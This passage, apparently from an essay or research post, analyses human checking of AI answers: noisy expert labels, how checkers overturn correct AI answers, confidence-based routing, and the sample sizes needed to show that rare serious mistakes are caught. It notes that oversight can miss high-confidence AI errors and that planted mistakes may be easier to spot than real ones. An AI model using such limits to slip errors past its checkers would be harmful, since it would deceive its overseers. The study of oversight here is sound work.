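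A simple model shows what such disagreement does to a test. Suppose each pair has a right answer, every researcher finds it with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If agreement is 77%, *q* is about 87%, so a perfect judge would score only about 87% against one researcher's labels. Noise in those labels also shrinks the measured effect of help. Help that raised true accuracy by 10 points would raise the score by only about 7, and detecting it would take nearly twice as many cases.

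The model may overestimate how accurate the labels are, because researchers trained in the same programmes could share mistaken tastes and so agree more often than they are right. A commenter on LessWrong's post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Longer study might prevent some disagreements, since Baig and colleagues found that some arose because one person had misread a proposal. But it wouldn't settle a dispute about whether a technique will work on systems that don't exist yet. Someone would have to carry out the proposals and compare the results to settle that, which would take years, and people would still disagree about which result mattered more.

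### When the AI is usually right

A checker can also make a good AI's answers worse. Recchia and colleagues' figures imply that, for every 100 AI answers, people overturned about 9 of the 25 wrong ones and 13 of the 75 right ones. That is how 75% became 71%. In general, checking yes-or-no answers improves accuracy only if:

share wrong × catch rate > share right × rate of overturning right answers

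The people in that experiment overturned about 18% of the AI's right answers. If they did the same with an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would overturn about 17 right answers out of every 100 answers they checked. Their final answers would then be less accurate than the AI's, even if they corrected all five wrong ones.

One solution is to have people check only the answers the AI is unsure about. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences correctly, which was better than the raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving the raters evidence raised it to 91.3%. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the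 cut-off for low confidence using the same sentences. The approach also can't catch mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

### Rare but serious mistakes

Lower average accuracy may be worth accepting if the checker catches mistakes that would do great harm. Suppose the participants in the experiment on threatened animals checked 1,000 facts, of which 50 were wrong, and otherwise behaved as before. People with AI explanations would judge about 95% of the facts correctly, compared with about 84% for people with the relevant paragraphs. But people with explanations would accept about 30 wrong facts, while people with paragraphs would accept about 10. People with paragraphs would also reject about 133 more correct facts. The paragraphs would still be the better choice if accepting a wrong fact did more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

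Few studies include enough serious mistakes to measure whether an assistant helps people catch them. Worledge and colleagues compared 204 reviews with the assistant and 204 without. Only 11 reviews in each set involved a defect that should have stopped the judgment. Students caught 8 of the 11 without the assistant and 9 with it.

If those were the true rates, showing that the assistant helped would take about 330 reviews of seriously defective cases in each group, by the usual formula for comparing two success rates. At the study's rate of 11 in 204, that is about 6,100 reviews per group, or 510 students per group checking 12 cases each. Researchers could cut this to 55 students per group by making half of the cases seriously defective. But people who find serious defects in half of their cases will probably look harder than court staff who rarely find one. In a sample of 92 real requests,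 the court had rejected none, although six had defects of this kind.

Showing that checkers almost never miss a serious mistake is harder still. If they catch all of *n* serious mistakes, the 95% upper limit on their true miss rate is about 3/*n*. To show that they miss fewer than 1 in 100, they would have to catch all of about 300 serious mistakes. If one AI answer in 1,000 contained such a mistake, people would have to check about 300,000 answers. Researchers could plant mistakes to reduce that number, as Irons and colleagues did on a small scale, but planted mistakes may be easier to spot than the ones a capable AI makes by itself.
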